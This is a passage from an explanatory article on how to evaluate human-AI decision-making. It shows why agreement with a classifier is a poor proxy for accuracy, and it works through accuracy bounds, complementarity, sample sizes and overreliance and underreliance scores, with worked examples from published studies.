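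To calculate the range, researchers need the classifier's accuracy on the cases that participants saw. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) used a loan model that was 85 per cent accurate overall but was right on only eight of the 12 applications chosen for the study. If participants agreed with the model 80 per cent of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 47 to 87 per cent. Using the model's overall accuracy would give 65 to 95 per cent. The paper also contains an early version of the range, but its example for 90 per cent agreement is wrong. It reports 43.3 to 77.7 per cent, whereas the formula gives 56.7 to 76.7 per cent.

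### Users who can't tell right predictions from wrong ones

A user without discernment follows right and wrong predictions equally often. If they follow a share *A* of each, they are right whenever they follow a right prediction or override a wrong one:

expected accuracy = *Ac* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *c*)

In the ten-case example, this is (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 58 per cent. Jakubik and colleagues had expected accuracy to be near the midpoint of the possible range, which is 70 per cent in this example. A user would need some discernment to reach 70 per cent.

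Under the formula, expected accuracy changes linearly with agreement, from 1 − *c* for a user who overrides everything to *c* for one who follows everything. Accuracy rises with agreement whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. If the classifier is right 70 per cent of the time, every ten extra points of agreement add four points of expected accuracy, up to the classifier's own 70 per cent, even though the user has become no better at spotting mistakes.

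A new feature can therefore raise both agreement and accuracy just by making people follow more predictions. In the used-car study, adding explanations and the separate assessments raised agreement by 9.2 points and accuracy from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. Because the advice was right three-quarters of the time, the extra agreement alone would account for 4.6 points of the 5.1-point gain in accuracy. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the added information made people follow the advice more without helping them recognise errors.

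A single user can look discerning by luck. Suppose the user in the ten-case example picks the seven predictions to follow at random. They have a 29 per cent chance of reaching 40 per cent accuracy, a 52.5 per cent chance of reaching 60, a 17.5 per cent chance of reaching 80 and a chance of just under 1 per cent of reaching 100, so they beat the classifier about 18 per cent of the time. Longer sessions do not always solve this. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows 95 of 100 predictions at random, from a classifier that is right on 60, has a 31 per cent chance of beating it.

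More agreement can also reduce accuracy if users know the task well. These users agree with right predictions more often than wrong ones because their own answers are usually right, and they may lose this advantage if they start deferring to the classifier. Berger and colleagues found that taking more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person but can reduce it when the person is more accurate. In one of their datasets, people classifying book reviews as positive or negative were right 88 per cent of the time without help, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. If they switched to the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagreed with it, regardless of who was right, they would agree with the AI more often but their accuracy would fall to 86 per cent.

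### Scoring the quality of reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, *Q*, for how well users choose which predictions to follow:

*Q* = (aided accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) ÷ (highest possible accuracy − lowest possible accuracy)

*Q* is 1 when the user's accuracy is the highest possible at their agreement rate, and 0 when it is the lowest possible. For the user in the ten-case example with an expected accuracy of 58 per cent, *Q* is (58 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.30.

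The score is hard to compare between users whose agreement rates differ. If the same user followed only half of the predictions, still without any discernment, their expected accuracy would fall to 50 per cent but their *Q* would rise to 0.50. This happens because the range moves as agreement changes, and the expected accuracy of a user without discernment changes position within it.

*Q* depends on the classifier's accuracy, *c*, because the highest and lowest possible user accuracies do, although Schoeffer and colleagues also describe it as independent of *c* and use it to compare studies. When users agree with a classifier more often than it is right, the expected *Q* for someone without discernment is 1 − *c*. Participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues scored 0.29, compared with an expected 0.33. Those in the other experiment scored 0.53, compared with an expected 0.43. The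 second group did show more discernment, but almost half of the difference between the two groups' scores comes from the classifiers' accuracy. It is safer to compare each group's accuracy with the accuracy expected from users without discernment at the same agreement rate.

### When the classifier is nearly always right

Agreement is the best guide to users' accuracy when the classifier is very accurate, because the range of possible user accuracies narrows as the classifier improves. With a perfect classifier, the agreement rate equals the users' accuracy. For any classifier that does better than chance, the width of the range is twice the smallest of three numbers: the agreement rate, the disagreement rate and the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time and users agree with it 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy must be between 85 and 95 per cent.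 Users who agreed with the same classifier 70 per cent of the time would be right in 65 to 75 per cent of cases, so in this example the group with the higher agreement rate must be more accurate.

Knowing that users were right somewhere between 85 and 95 per cent of the time is not enough to tell whether the classifier helped them, because that depends on how often they would have been right without it. Their accuracy rose if they would have been right 80 per cent of the time alone, and fell if they would have been right 97 per cent of the time. If their accuracy alone would have been within the range, we would need to know their actual accuracy with the classifier to tell whether it helped.

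If researchers know how accurate users are without help, the lowest accuracy consistent with the agreement rate is sometimes enough to show a gain. In Lai and Tan's hotel study, people who saw the influential words shaded agreed 78.7 per cent of the time with a classifier that was right 87 per cent of the time. They were therefore right at least 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for people without help.

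A narrow range of possible accuracy can also hide large differences in how well users catch mistakes. Out of 100 cases, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy gets five wrong, and users with a 90 per cent agreement rate override ten predictions. If the users' accuracy is 95 per cent, they caught all five mistakes. If it is 85 per cent, they caught none. An organisation that employs people mainly to catch the classifier's mistakes could not tell from the agreement rate whether they do.

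Some experts come close to the top of the range. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI tools that look for bleeding inside the skull were right on 90.1 per cent of scans, and radiologists who could see the tools' results were right on 99.5 per cent. These figures imply an agreement rate of about 90 per cent. Users without discernment who agreed with the tools equally often would have been right only about 82 per cent of the time.

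### More than two options

When there are more than two possible answers, a user can override a wrong prediction and still be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which an AI model had low confidence, along with the model's two most likely answers. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9 per cent of the time.

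The highest possible accuracy stays the same with more options, because users might still replace every wrong prediction they override with the right answer. The lowest also stays the same unless *A* and *c* add up to less than 100 per cent, in which case it falls to zero. The expected accuracy of users without discernment changes more. If they gave the right answer in only 28.9 per cent of the cases where they overrode a wrong prediction, the user in the ten-case example would have an expected accuracy of about 52 per cent instead of 58.

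With two options, researchers can calculate how often each of the four outcomes occurred from the agreement rate, users' aided accuracy and the classifier's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues did this with Liu's published averages. With more options, researchers also need the individual decisions to count the cases where users and the classifier chose different wrong options.

### Unequal costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but missing a cancer is usually worse than calling a healthy patient back for another scan. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that junior residents, doctors in the early years of specialist training, agreed with an AI system on 81.4 per cent of readings. They disagreed with it on 838 readings:

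| | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Resident wrong, AI right | 502 | 58 |
| AI wrong, resident right | 97 | 181 |

If the residents had accepted the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it, they would have missed 405 fewer cancers but raised 123 more false alarms. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which neither the agreement rate nor overall accuracy reflects.

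Advice can change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without recommendations from a simulated AI, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. In a police investigation, the same change would mean more false accusations and fewer missed suspects.

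Schoeffer and colleagues suggest replacing accuracy with a measure that can penalise following a wrong prediction more heavily than overriding a correct one. This does not fully solve the problem, because following a wrong prediction can lead to either a missed cancer or a false alarm. A better approach is to calculate the range separately for scans the classifier labels as cancer and scans it labels as healthy, using the agreement rate and the classifier's accuracy for each label. Following a wrong prediction results in a false alarm in the first group and a missed cancer in the second.

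### Disputed or unknown answers

Researchers cannot calculate *c* without knowing the right answers, which are sometimes impossible to know. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied predictions of whether patients in a coma after cardiac arrest would recover. Of the 2,676 patients, 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment.

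The researchers trained models using ten defensible ways to handle these unknown outcomes. The models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6 per cent of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10 per cent. Good performance on the known cases is therefore weak evidence of which model to believe on the others.

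When some outcomes are unknown, the range of possible accuracies can be so wide that it is almost useless. Suppose only 38 per cent of cases have known outcomes, as in the cardiac arrest data, and a classifier is right on 95 per cent of those. Its accuracy over all cases could be anywhere from about 36 to 98 per cent. If doctors agreed with it 90 per cent of the time, their own accuracy could be from about 26 to 100 per cent.

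Even a known outcome may only stand in for the one a decision-maker cares about, as when an arrest stands in for a crime. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses such recorded outcomes, called proxy labels. A user who overrides a prediction for a good reason can look wrong because the proxy label does not reflect that reason. If several sets of answers are defensible, researchers can calculate the classifier's accuracy and the range of possible user accuracy under each, and report whether their conclusion depends on the choice.

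## Comparing users with and without the classifier

To tell whether a classifier has helped its users, researchers need to know how accurate the users were without it. The same rise in agreement can accompany better or worse decisions, depending on that initial accuracy.

### How switching changes accuracy

Seeing a prediction can change a user's accuracy only on cases where one of them is right and the other is wrong. If only the classifier is right, a user who switches corrects a mistake. If only the user is right, a user who switches makes one. If both are wrong in different ways, switching replaces one wrong answer with another. Therefore:

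change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the classifier is right × switch rate there) − (share of cases where only the user is right × switch rate there)

Like the formula for estimating the switch rate from an unaided group, this assumes that people keep answers that match the classifier's and that seeing its prediction does not change how they form their own answers.

Berger and colleagues use an equivalent formula. In their ten datasets, the AI alone was right in 21 per cent of cases, and people switched in 34 per cent of those. The person alone was right in 13 per cent of cases, and people switched in 20 per cent of those. The formula gives a gain of 7.1 − 2.6 = 4.5 percentage points.

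However, their estimates of people's accuracy with and without advice imply a gain of only about three points. One likely reason for the difference is that the formula counts random changes towards the AI's answer but not those away from it. Such changes could occur in the two colonoscopy datasets, for example, because doctors judged the same videos again at least two weeks later. It is therefore better to measure the change in accuracy directly and use the formula to understand where it came from.

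The formula becomes simpler if people switch equally often whether the classifier is right or wrong. Cases where both are right count towards both the classifier's accuracy, *c*, and the users' unaided accuracy, *u*. The difference between the two shares in the formula is therefore *c* − *u*, and:

change in accuracy = *s*(*c* − *u*)

This is true even if users and the classifier tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

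Suppose users are right 75 per cent of the time alone on a task with two options, and they switch in half of their disagreements with the classifier. If their errors are independent of the classifier's, a classifier with 60 per cent accuracy and one with 90 per cent accuracy have these effects:

| | 60% classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier is right | 15% | 22.5% |
| Only the user is right | 30% | 7.5% |
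| Agreement without seeing predictions | 55% | 70% |
| Agreement when seeing predictions | 77.5% | 85% |
| Unaided accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Aided accuracy | 67.5% | 82.5% |

Agreement rises with both classifiers, but accuracy rises by 7.5 points with the better one and falls by 7.5 points with the worse one. Agreement rises more with the worse classifier (22.5 points, compared with 15) because users start out disagreeing with it more often and so have more chances to switch to its answer. A researcher who treated the increase in agreement as a sign of success would choose the classifier that makes users less accurate.

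Users can avoid the loss if they are good enough at telling when the classifier is right. With the 60 per cent classifier, cases where only the user is right are twice as common as cases where only the classifier is right. Users therefore gain accuracy only if they switch to the classifier's answer more than twice as often when it is right as when it is wrong. For example, if they switched in 60 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 30 per cent of those where it was wrong, their accuracy would stay at 75 per cent.

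### Measuring unaided accuracy

The most direct way to measure how a classifier changes users' accuracy is to randomly assign people to work with or without it on the same cases. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this with three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Some worked without help. The others saw an AI system's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. Each group had about 100 people.

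The unaided group should be part of the same experiment as the aided group. Bansal and colleagues measured unaided accuracy in a pilot study, where workers classified 87 per cent of beer reviews correctly. In the main experiment, unaided workers got only 82 per cent right, perhaps because the reviews or the workers were different. Workers with the AI's help got 89 per cent right. Comparing them with the pilot workers would have made the AI seem to add two percentage points instead of seven.

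Researchers can also have each person alternate between blocks of cases with and without the classifier, as Tejeda and colleagues did in their image experiments. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. Each case should appear equally often with and without the prediction, and the order of the blocks should vary from person to person so that practice does not favour either condition. People may still learn something from the classifier and use it in the unaided blocks, which would make the classifier's help look smaller than it is.

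Both groups need a reason to answer correctly. If unaided people have nothing to gain from thinking, some will guess, and the classifier will look more useful than it would be to people who were trying. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correctly classified review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90 per cent or a dollar for above 95 per cent. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, so nobody could earn the bonus by always copying it.

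First answers from a two-answer study are a weaker baseline. People may correct some mistakes just by looking at a case again, and a before-and-after comparison counts those corrections as part of the classifier's effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that answers twice without seeing a prediction.

Random assignment can show whether accuracy changed even when researchers cannot tell how accurate the decisions were. When the judge in Dane County required cash bail, nobody could observe how the arrested person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues still found a way to compare the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation.

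The judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. Researchers can directly count only the mistaken releases. But the number of people wrongly required to post bail equals the number who would not offend if released, minus the number the judge released who did not offend. Random assignment makes the first of these numbers about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them.

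For example, suppose that without the recommendation, the judge releases 72 of every 100 people, and 12 of those released offend. With the recommendation, the judge releases 70, and 10 offend. In both groups, 60 of the people released do not offend, so the judge wrongly requires bail equally often. The recommendation therefore prevents two mistakes per 100 cases, although the total number of mistakes is still unknown. In the real trial, agreement with the recommendation rose, but the judge's error rate did not change detectably.

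### How many decisions to collect

Changes in accuracy are often small, so detecting them takes many decisions. For two separate groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual calculation is:

decisions per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A study needs about 1,250 decisions per arm, or 63 people judging 20 cases each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 75 per cent accuracy at the 5 per cent significance level. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, where 7.85 is the constant for that chance of detection and significance level. Halving the difference makes the required number about four times as large.

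As with agreement rates, researchers have to allow for the similarity between decisions by the same person. With 20 decisions per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each arm needs about 3,600 decisions from 181 people. The used-car study by Mishra and colleagues suggests that people may differ less in accuracy than in willingness to follow advice, so the correlation could be lower. With a correlation of 0.02, 87 people per arm would be enough.

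If the same people work with and without the classifier, most of the differences in their ability cancel out. A total of about 63 people judging 20 cases in each condition could then be enough, if the classifier helps them all to a similar degree. Either design also needs enough different cases for the result to apply to cases outside the study.

Researchers can use *s*(*c* − *u*) to estimate how large a change in accuracy to expect. Suppose users are right 75 per cent of the time and the classifier 80 per cent, and users switch in 35 per cent of disagreements. Accuracy would rise by 1.75 points, and detecting that would take about 9,400 decisions per arm. If the users' errors were independent of the classifier's, agreement would rise from 65 to about 77 per cent, and detecting that would take about 210 decisions per arm. A study with a few hundred decisions per arm could therefore easily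 show that the classifier influenced users but would have little chance of showing whether it made them more accurate.

In the Dane County trial, the judge's estimated switch rate was about 19 per cent. If the recommendations were ten points less accurate than the judge, equal switching would have lowered the judge's accuracy by about two points. The trial had around 950 cases in each group, far too few to detect such a change reliably. Its result rules out a large effect on accuracy but is compatible with slight harm or slight benefit.

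### Users alone, the classifier alone and the better of the two

Comparing users' accuracy with and without the classifier shows whether it helped them. This is the comparison that matters when a person has to make the decision anyway, for example because the law requires it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement over users alone "human augmentation".

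Comparing aided accuracy with the classifier's own accuracy shows whether it is worth having a person make the final decision instead of following every prediction automatically. This requires no extra participants, because researchers can score the classifier's predictions on the cases they have already chosen.

Complementarity usually means that users and the classifier together are more accurate than whichever of them does better alone. Schoeffer and colleagues instead use the term when people with a classifier do better than the classifier alone. The two definitions give the same result if the classifier is more accurate than its users, but can differ if the users are more accurate. In the example with the 60 per cent classifier, aided users are right 67.5 per cent of the time. This is complementarity by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition but not by the first, because the users would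 have been right 75 per cent of the time without the classifier.

The results of several experiments show how much the choice of comparison matters:

| Task | Users alone | Classifier alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Income (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Bird photographs (reported by Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |

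The classifier helped users in all four experiments, but they achieved complementarity only in the last two. In the other two, the hotel and income studies, users would have given more correct answers by following every prediction. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's accuracy, and in all eight the AI alone did better than people making decisions with its help.

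Complementarity, where users with the classifier are more accurate than either alone, is also evidence of discernment. Suppose users have accuracy *u*, the classifier has accuracy *c*, and users switch to its answer in a share *s* of disagreements, equally often whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy is then *u* + *s*(*c* − *u*), which lies between *u* and *c*. Equal switching could have added at most two points to the accuracy of people judging beer reviews, but they gained seven. People classifying birds were more accurate than the classifier, so equal switching would have made them worse. They gained nine points, so they must have followed it much more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

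### What makes complementarity possible

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, these effects would be a gain of about six points and a loss of about two.

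The reported gain over people alone is probably too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments showing such a gain were more likely to be published, and they did not correct for this. They found no similar signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, people or the classifier. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to the effect of any particular classifier.

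The results varied partly with whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When the AI was more accurate, adding it helped people considerably (*g* = 0.74), but people with AI did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When people were more accurate, people with AI did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice about it. They compare the bird experiment with one on detecting fake hotel reviews, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI. People judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was right 73 per cent of the time.

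This explanation is plausible because a person who is close to guessing will be right on some of the AI's mistakes by luck, but can't tell which answers to keep. It also suggests that complementarity may become rarer as AI systems improve. As the AI's lead grows, it can give more help to a person who must decide, but that person is likely to add less. The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, and today's systems are much more capable.

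The user and the classifier also need to make different mistakes. Bansal and colleagues chose reviews on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to leave room for each to correct the other. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in all three tasks, but accuracy rose much less for book reviews (about 2 per cent in relative terms) than for LSAT questions (about 20 per cent). The AI was right on many of the LSAT questions and beer reviews that people found hard, but on few of the hard book reviews, so the formula's share of cases where only the classifier was right was smaller for book reviews.

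Explanations did not increase these gains. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and the extra correct answers and extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence had a significant effect on average.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they let people check the answer. If an AI system says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path, a person can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. But highlighting the words that influenced a classifier does not let anyone check whether a hotel review is fake. In 21 of the 29 comparisons the paper lists, people with AI and explanations did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other eight, they did. Explanations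 clearly made this possible in five of those, and in all five people could use them to check the answer. In the remaining three, people also outperformed both when they had only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

Researchers can also use unaided answers to test other ways of combining people and classifiers. Berger and colleagues used them to simulate a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The second person had to decide 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation that can provide a second person may therefore make more accurate decisions by not showing people the predictions.

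### When agreement and accuracy tell different stories

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies. All four had fairly high agreement rates, but the AI's effect on accuracy varied widely. The paper reports this effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with the AI divided by the odds without it, so a value of 1 means no change.

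| Study | Clinicians | Agreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 1.21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 1.61 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 2.00 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 1.06 |

The X-ray and MRI studies had almost the same agreement rate. But accuracy rose by about nine percentage points in the X-ray study and only about one point in the MRI study, judging by the answers that clinicians changed for better and for worse. The endoscopy study had the highest agreement rate and a gain of about three points.

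The formula helps explain two of these results. The radiologists reading MRI scans were right 79 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's answer, and the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. If they were equally likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong, they could have gained at most one point. The clinicians reading heart traces were right 56 per cent of the time and the AI 70 per cent, so switching in the same way would have improved their accuracy. The X-ray result is less certain, because seven clinicians judged only 12 images each.

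All four studies used clinicians' first answers as the baseline. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video again before giving their final answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the second viewing.

Campagner and colleagues also calculate that clinicians would need to make 19 decisions with the AI to avoid one mistake on the MRI scans. But a gain of one percentage point means avoiding one mistake in roughly 90 or 100 decisions. The figures differ because they calculated theirs from the size of the gain relative to differences between radiologists, not from the number of mistakes avoided. The change in accuracy itself is a better basis for deciding whether a classifier is worth its cost.

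*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy in an experiment that compared people's judgements with and without help from a language model. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each person worked through five blocks of 20 cases in varying order, one without help and four with labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Some of the labelled blocks also included explanations or highlighted text. The researchers arranged for 80 per cent of the labels to be right.

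Across both groups, people were right about 70.5 per cent of the time on their own and 72.3 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's labels without explanations. Because there were only two possible answers, the agreement rates can be calculated from the published figures. People's answers matched the AI's label about 72 per cent of the time when they didn't see it and 81 per cent when they did, so agreement rose by about nine points while accuracy rose by less than two.

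The net gain was small because two larger effects partly offset each other. People's accuracy rose from about 76 to 83 per cent when the AI was right and fell from about 47 to 29 per cent when it was wrong. The unaided answers imply that people switched to the AI's answer in about 28 per cent of disagreements where the AI was right and 38 per cent of those where it was wrong. That difference could be due to chance, since each block had only four wrong labels, but it gives no sign that people could recognise the AI's mistakes.

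With all four kinds of help taken together, people did significantly better with the AI than without it, by about three points, but they did worse than the AI alone in every condition. The experienced tutors gained less than the people recruited online, mainly because the tutors more often rejected correct labels. Chen and colleagues also found that people took longer over each case when they saw explanations, but were not significantly more accurate.

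Two more recent studies of language-model explanations reached opposite conclusions. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported an answer decided quickly, but relied too much on the explanations and were less accurate than people who had the full document.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its predictions got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5 per cent right. The explanations increased agreement with correct predictions from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and correct answers when the prediction was wrong from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent.

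People who saw these explanations were clearly more accurate than the model. It is less clear that they did better than they would have unaided, because every group in this comparison saw the model's predictions. In the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, unaided workers got 67 per cent of a different set of LSAT questions right. If the people in the newer study were equally good, seeing predictions with explanations improved their accuracy by only about five points, and seeing predictions alone made it much worse.

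## Scoring each decision to follow or override advice

People using a classifier can err by following a wrong prediction or by overriding a right one. Aided accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so if it stays the same after a redesign, researchers cannot tell whether nothing changed or one kind replaced the other. Several scores measure the two separately. They all require the ground truth, and some also require the answer the user gave before seeing the prediction.

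### One hundred decisions

Suppose users make 100 decisions with two options. They answer, see the classifier's prediction and answer again.

| First answer and prediction | Cases | Users switch in |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 0 |
| Only the user right | 12 | 3 |
| Only the classifier right | 22 | 11 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 |

Users alone are right on 70 of 100 cases, and the classifier is right on 80. They agree on 66 cases from the start, and users switch to the classifier's answer on another 14, so final agreement is 80 per cent. Users end up right on 78 cases: the 58 where both were right from the start, the nine where users kept a right answer against wrong advice, and the 11 where they switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

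*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests for excessive reliance. The simplest is whether users accept advice more often than it is right. The advice was right 80 per cent of the time and these users accepted it 80 per cent of the time, so they pass, even though they followed 11 wrong predictions and overrode 11 right ones.

They pass because the two kinds of mistake cancel out:

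agreement rate − classifier's accuracy = share wrongly followed − share wrongly overridden

The difference is zero whenever users make equally many mistakes of each kind, whether they make none or 20 of each.

### Overreliance and underreliance

The most direct scores treat right and wrong predictions separately:

overreliance = wrong predictions followed ÷ all wrong predictions

underreliance = right predictions overridden ÷ all right predictions

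In the example, users followed 11 of the classifier's 20 wrong predictions, an overreliance rate of 55 per cent, and overrode 11 of its 80 right predictions, an underreliance rate of about 14 per cent. The number of mistakes is the same, but the rates differ because the classifier was right four times as often as it was wrong.

Researchers can calculate both scores from a single answer per case, because neither formula uses the answer a user gave before seeing the advice. This is also the scores' main weakness. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether users relied on the advice or would have reached the same result anyway. In the example, users followed 11 wrong predictions, but eight of these matched mistakes they had already made, so the classifier changed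 only the other three answers.

These users would have an overreliance score of 40 per cent even if they never saw a prediction, because their own answers match eight of the 20 wrong predictions. Their underreliance score would be 27.5 per cent. Showing them the predictions raised overreliance by 15 percentage points, to 55 per cent, and halved underreliance. A designer who saw only the 55 per cent figure might add warnings against trusting the classifier, when the larger problem is that users find these cases hard.

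The same thing happens with real decisions. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish doctors and medical students to diagnose ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants first diagnosed the images alone, then saw them again in a new order with diagnoses from a made-up AI system that was wrong on three of the images. They made 777 decisions about those three images with the system's help, and 585 were wrong. In 411 of the 585, the participant had also been wrong without help, and they had abandoned a right diagnosis in only 174.

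Even those 174 changes may not all be due to the advice. In 44 decisions, the participant and the system were both wrong at first and the participant then gave the right diagnosis, which cannot have come from following the system. People evidently changed some answers just because they looked again. There were also three possible diagnoses, so a participant and the system could both be wrong but disagree. Some of the 585 wrong answers may therefore not have matched the advice, so overreliance was at most 75 per cent.

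A one-answer study can avoid much of this problem by including an unaided group. Researchers can report how often that group's answers match the wrong predictions and differ from the right ones, next to the same figures for people who saw the predictions. In the example, the unaided group matches 40 per cent of the wrong predictions, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw them, and differs from 27.5 per cent of the right ones, compared with 14 per cent.

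### Scoring only the disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out every case where the first answer matches the advice. That leaves cases where only the user or only the classifier is right, and each has its own score:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

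relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

In the example, relative AI reliance is 11 ÷ 22 = 50 per cent and relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 12 = 75 per cent. Higher is better for both.

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out cases where the user's first answer matches the advice. If the user keeps that answer, nobody can observe whether they relied on the advice or on themselves. If they abandon it, they are relying on neither. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise warns against inferring reliance in these cases. Schemmer and colleagues add the ethical reason that persuading someone to give up a right answer is very different from failing to correct someone who was already wrong.

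But because both relative scores leave these cases out, they can't show whether advice that confirms a user's mistake stops the user from having second thoughts. A wrong diagnosis is also just as bad for the patient if the doctor reached it alone. To find out how often mistakes get through when its classifier is wrong, an organisation still needs the error rate over all 20 wrong predictions.

The change in accuracy depends on the two relative scores and on how many cases only the classifier or only the user gets right. Relative AI reliance is the switch rate where only the classifier is right, and relative self-reliance is one minus the switch rate where only the user is right. Users switched on half of the 22 cases where only the classifier was right and a quarter of the 12 where only they were right, so accuracy rose by (22 × 0.50) − (12 × 0.25) = 8 percentage points, from 70 to 78 per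 cent. Good scores do not guarantee a gain, however. If users alone had been right on 44 cases instead of 12, the same switch rates would have left accuracy unchanged.

Researchers also need to read the two scores together. A user who never switches has a relative self-reliance of 100 per cent and a relative AI reliance of zero. A user who always switches has the opposite, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50 on each. None of them is telling right advice from wrong, and each user's scores add up to 100. A total above 100, such as the 125 in the example, means that users switched more readily when the classifier was right. Figliè and colleagues make the same comparison in their third test, which classes reliance as excessive when the total is below 100.

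Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. Each of the 200 participants classified 16 reviews, saw a classifier's prediction for each one and could then change their answer. Half also saw the words that had influenced the classifier. The classifier was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

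| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people who saw only the prediction could recognise wrong advice. The other score suggests otherwise, because these people also kept their own answer about 70 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They were almost equally reluctant to switch whether their answer was right or wrong.

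When people saw highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose by nine points (p = .05), while the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant (p = .54). The researchers concluded that the explanations had not simply made people follow more advice, because that would have significantly lowered relative self-reliance. This conclusion is too strong, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in relative self-reliance, calculated from the reported test, runs from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five. The highlights may have made people more willing to give up right answers by nearly as much as they made them more willing to correct wrong ones.

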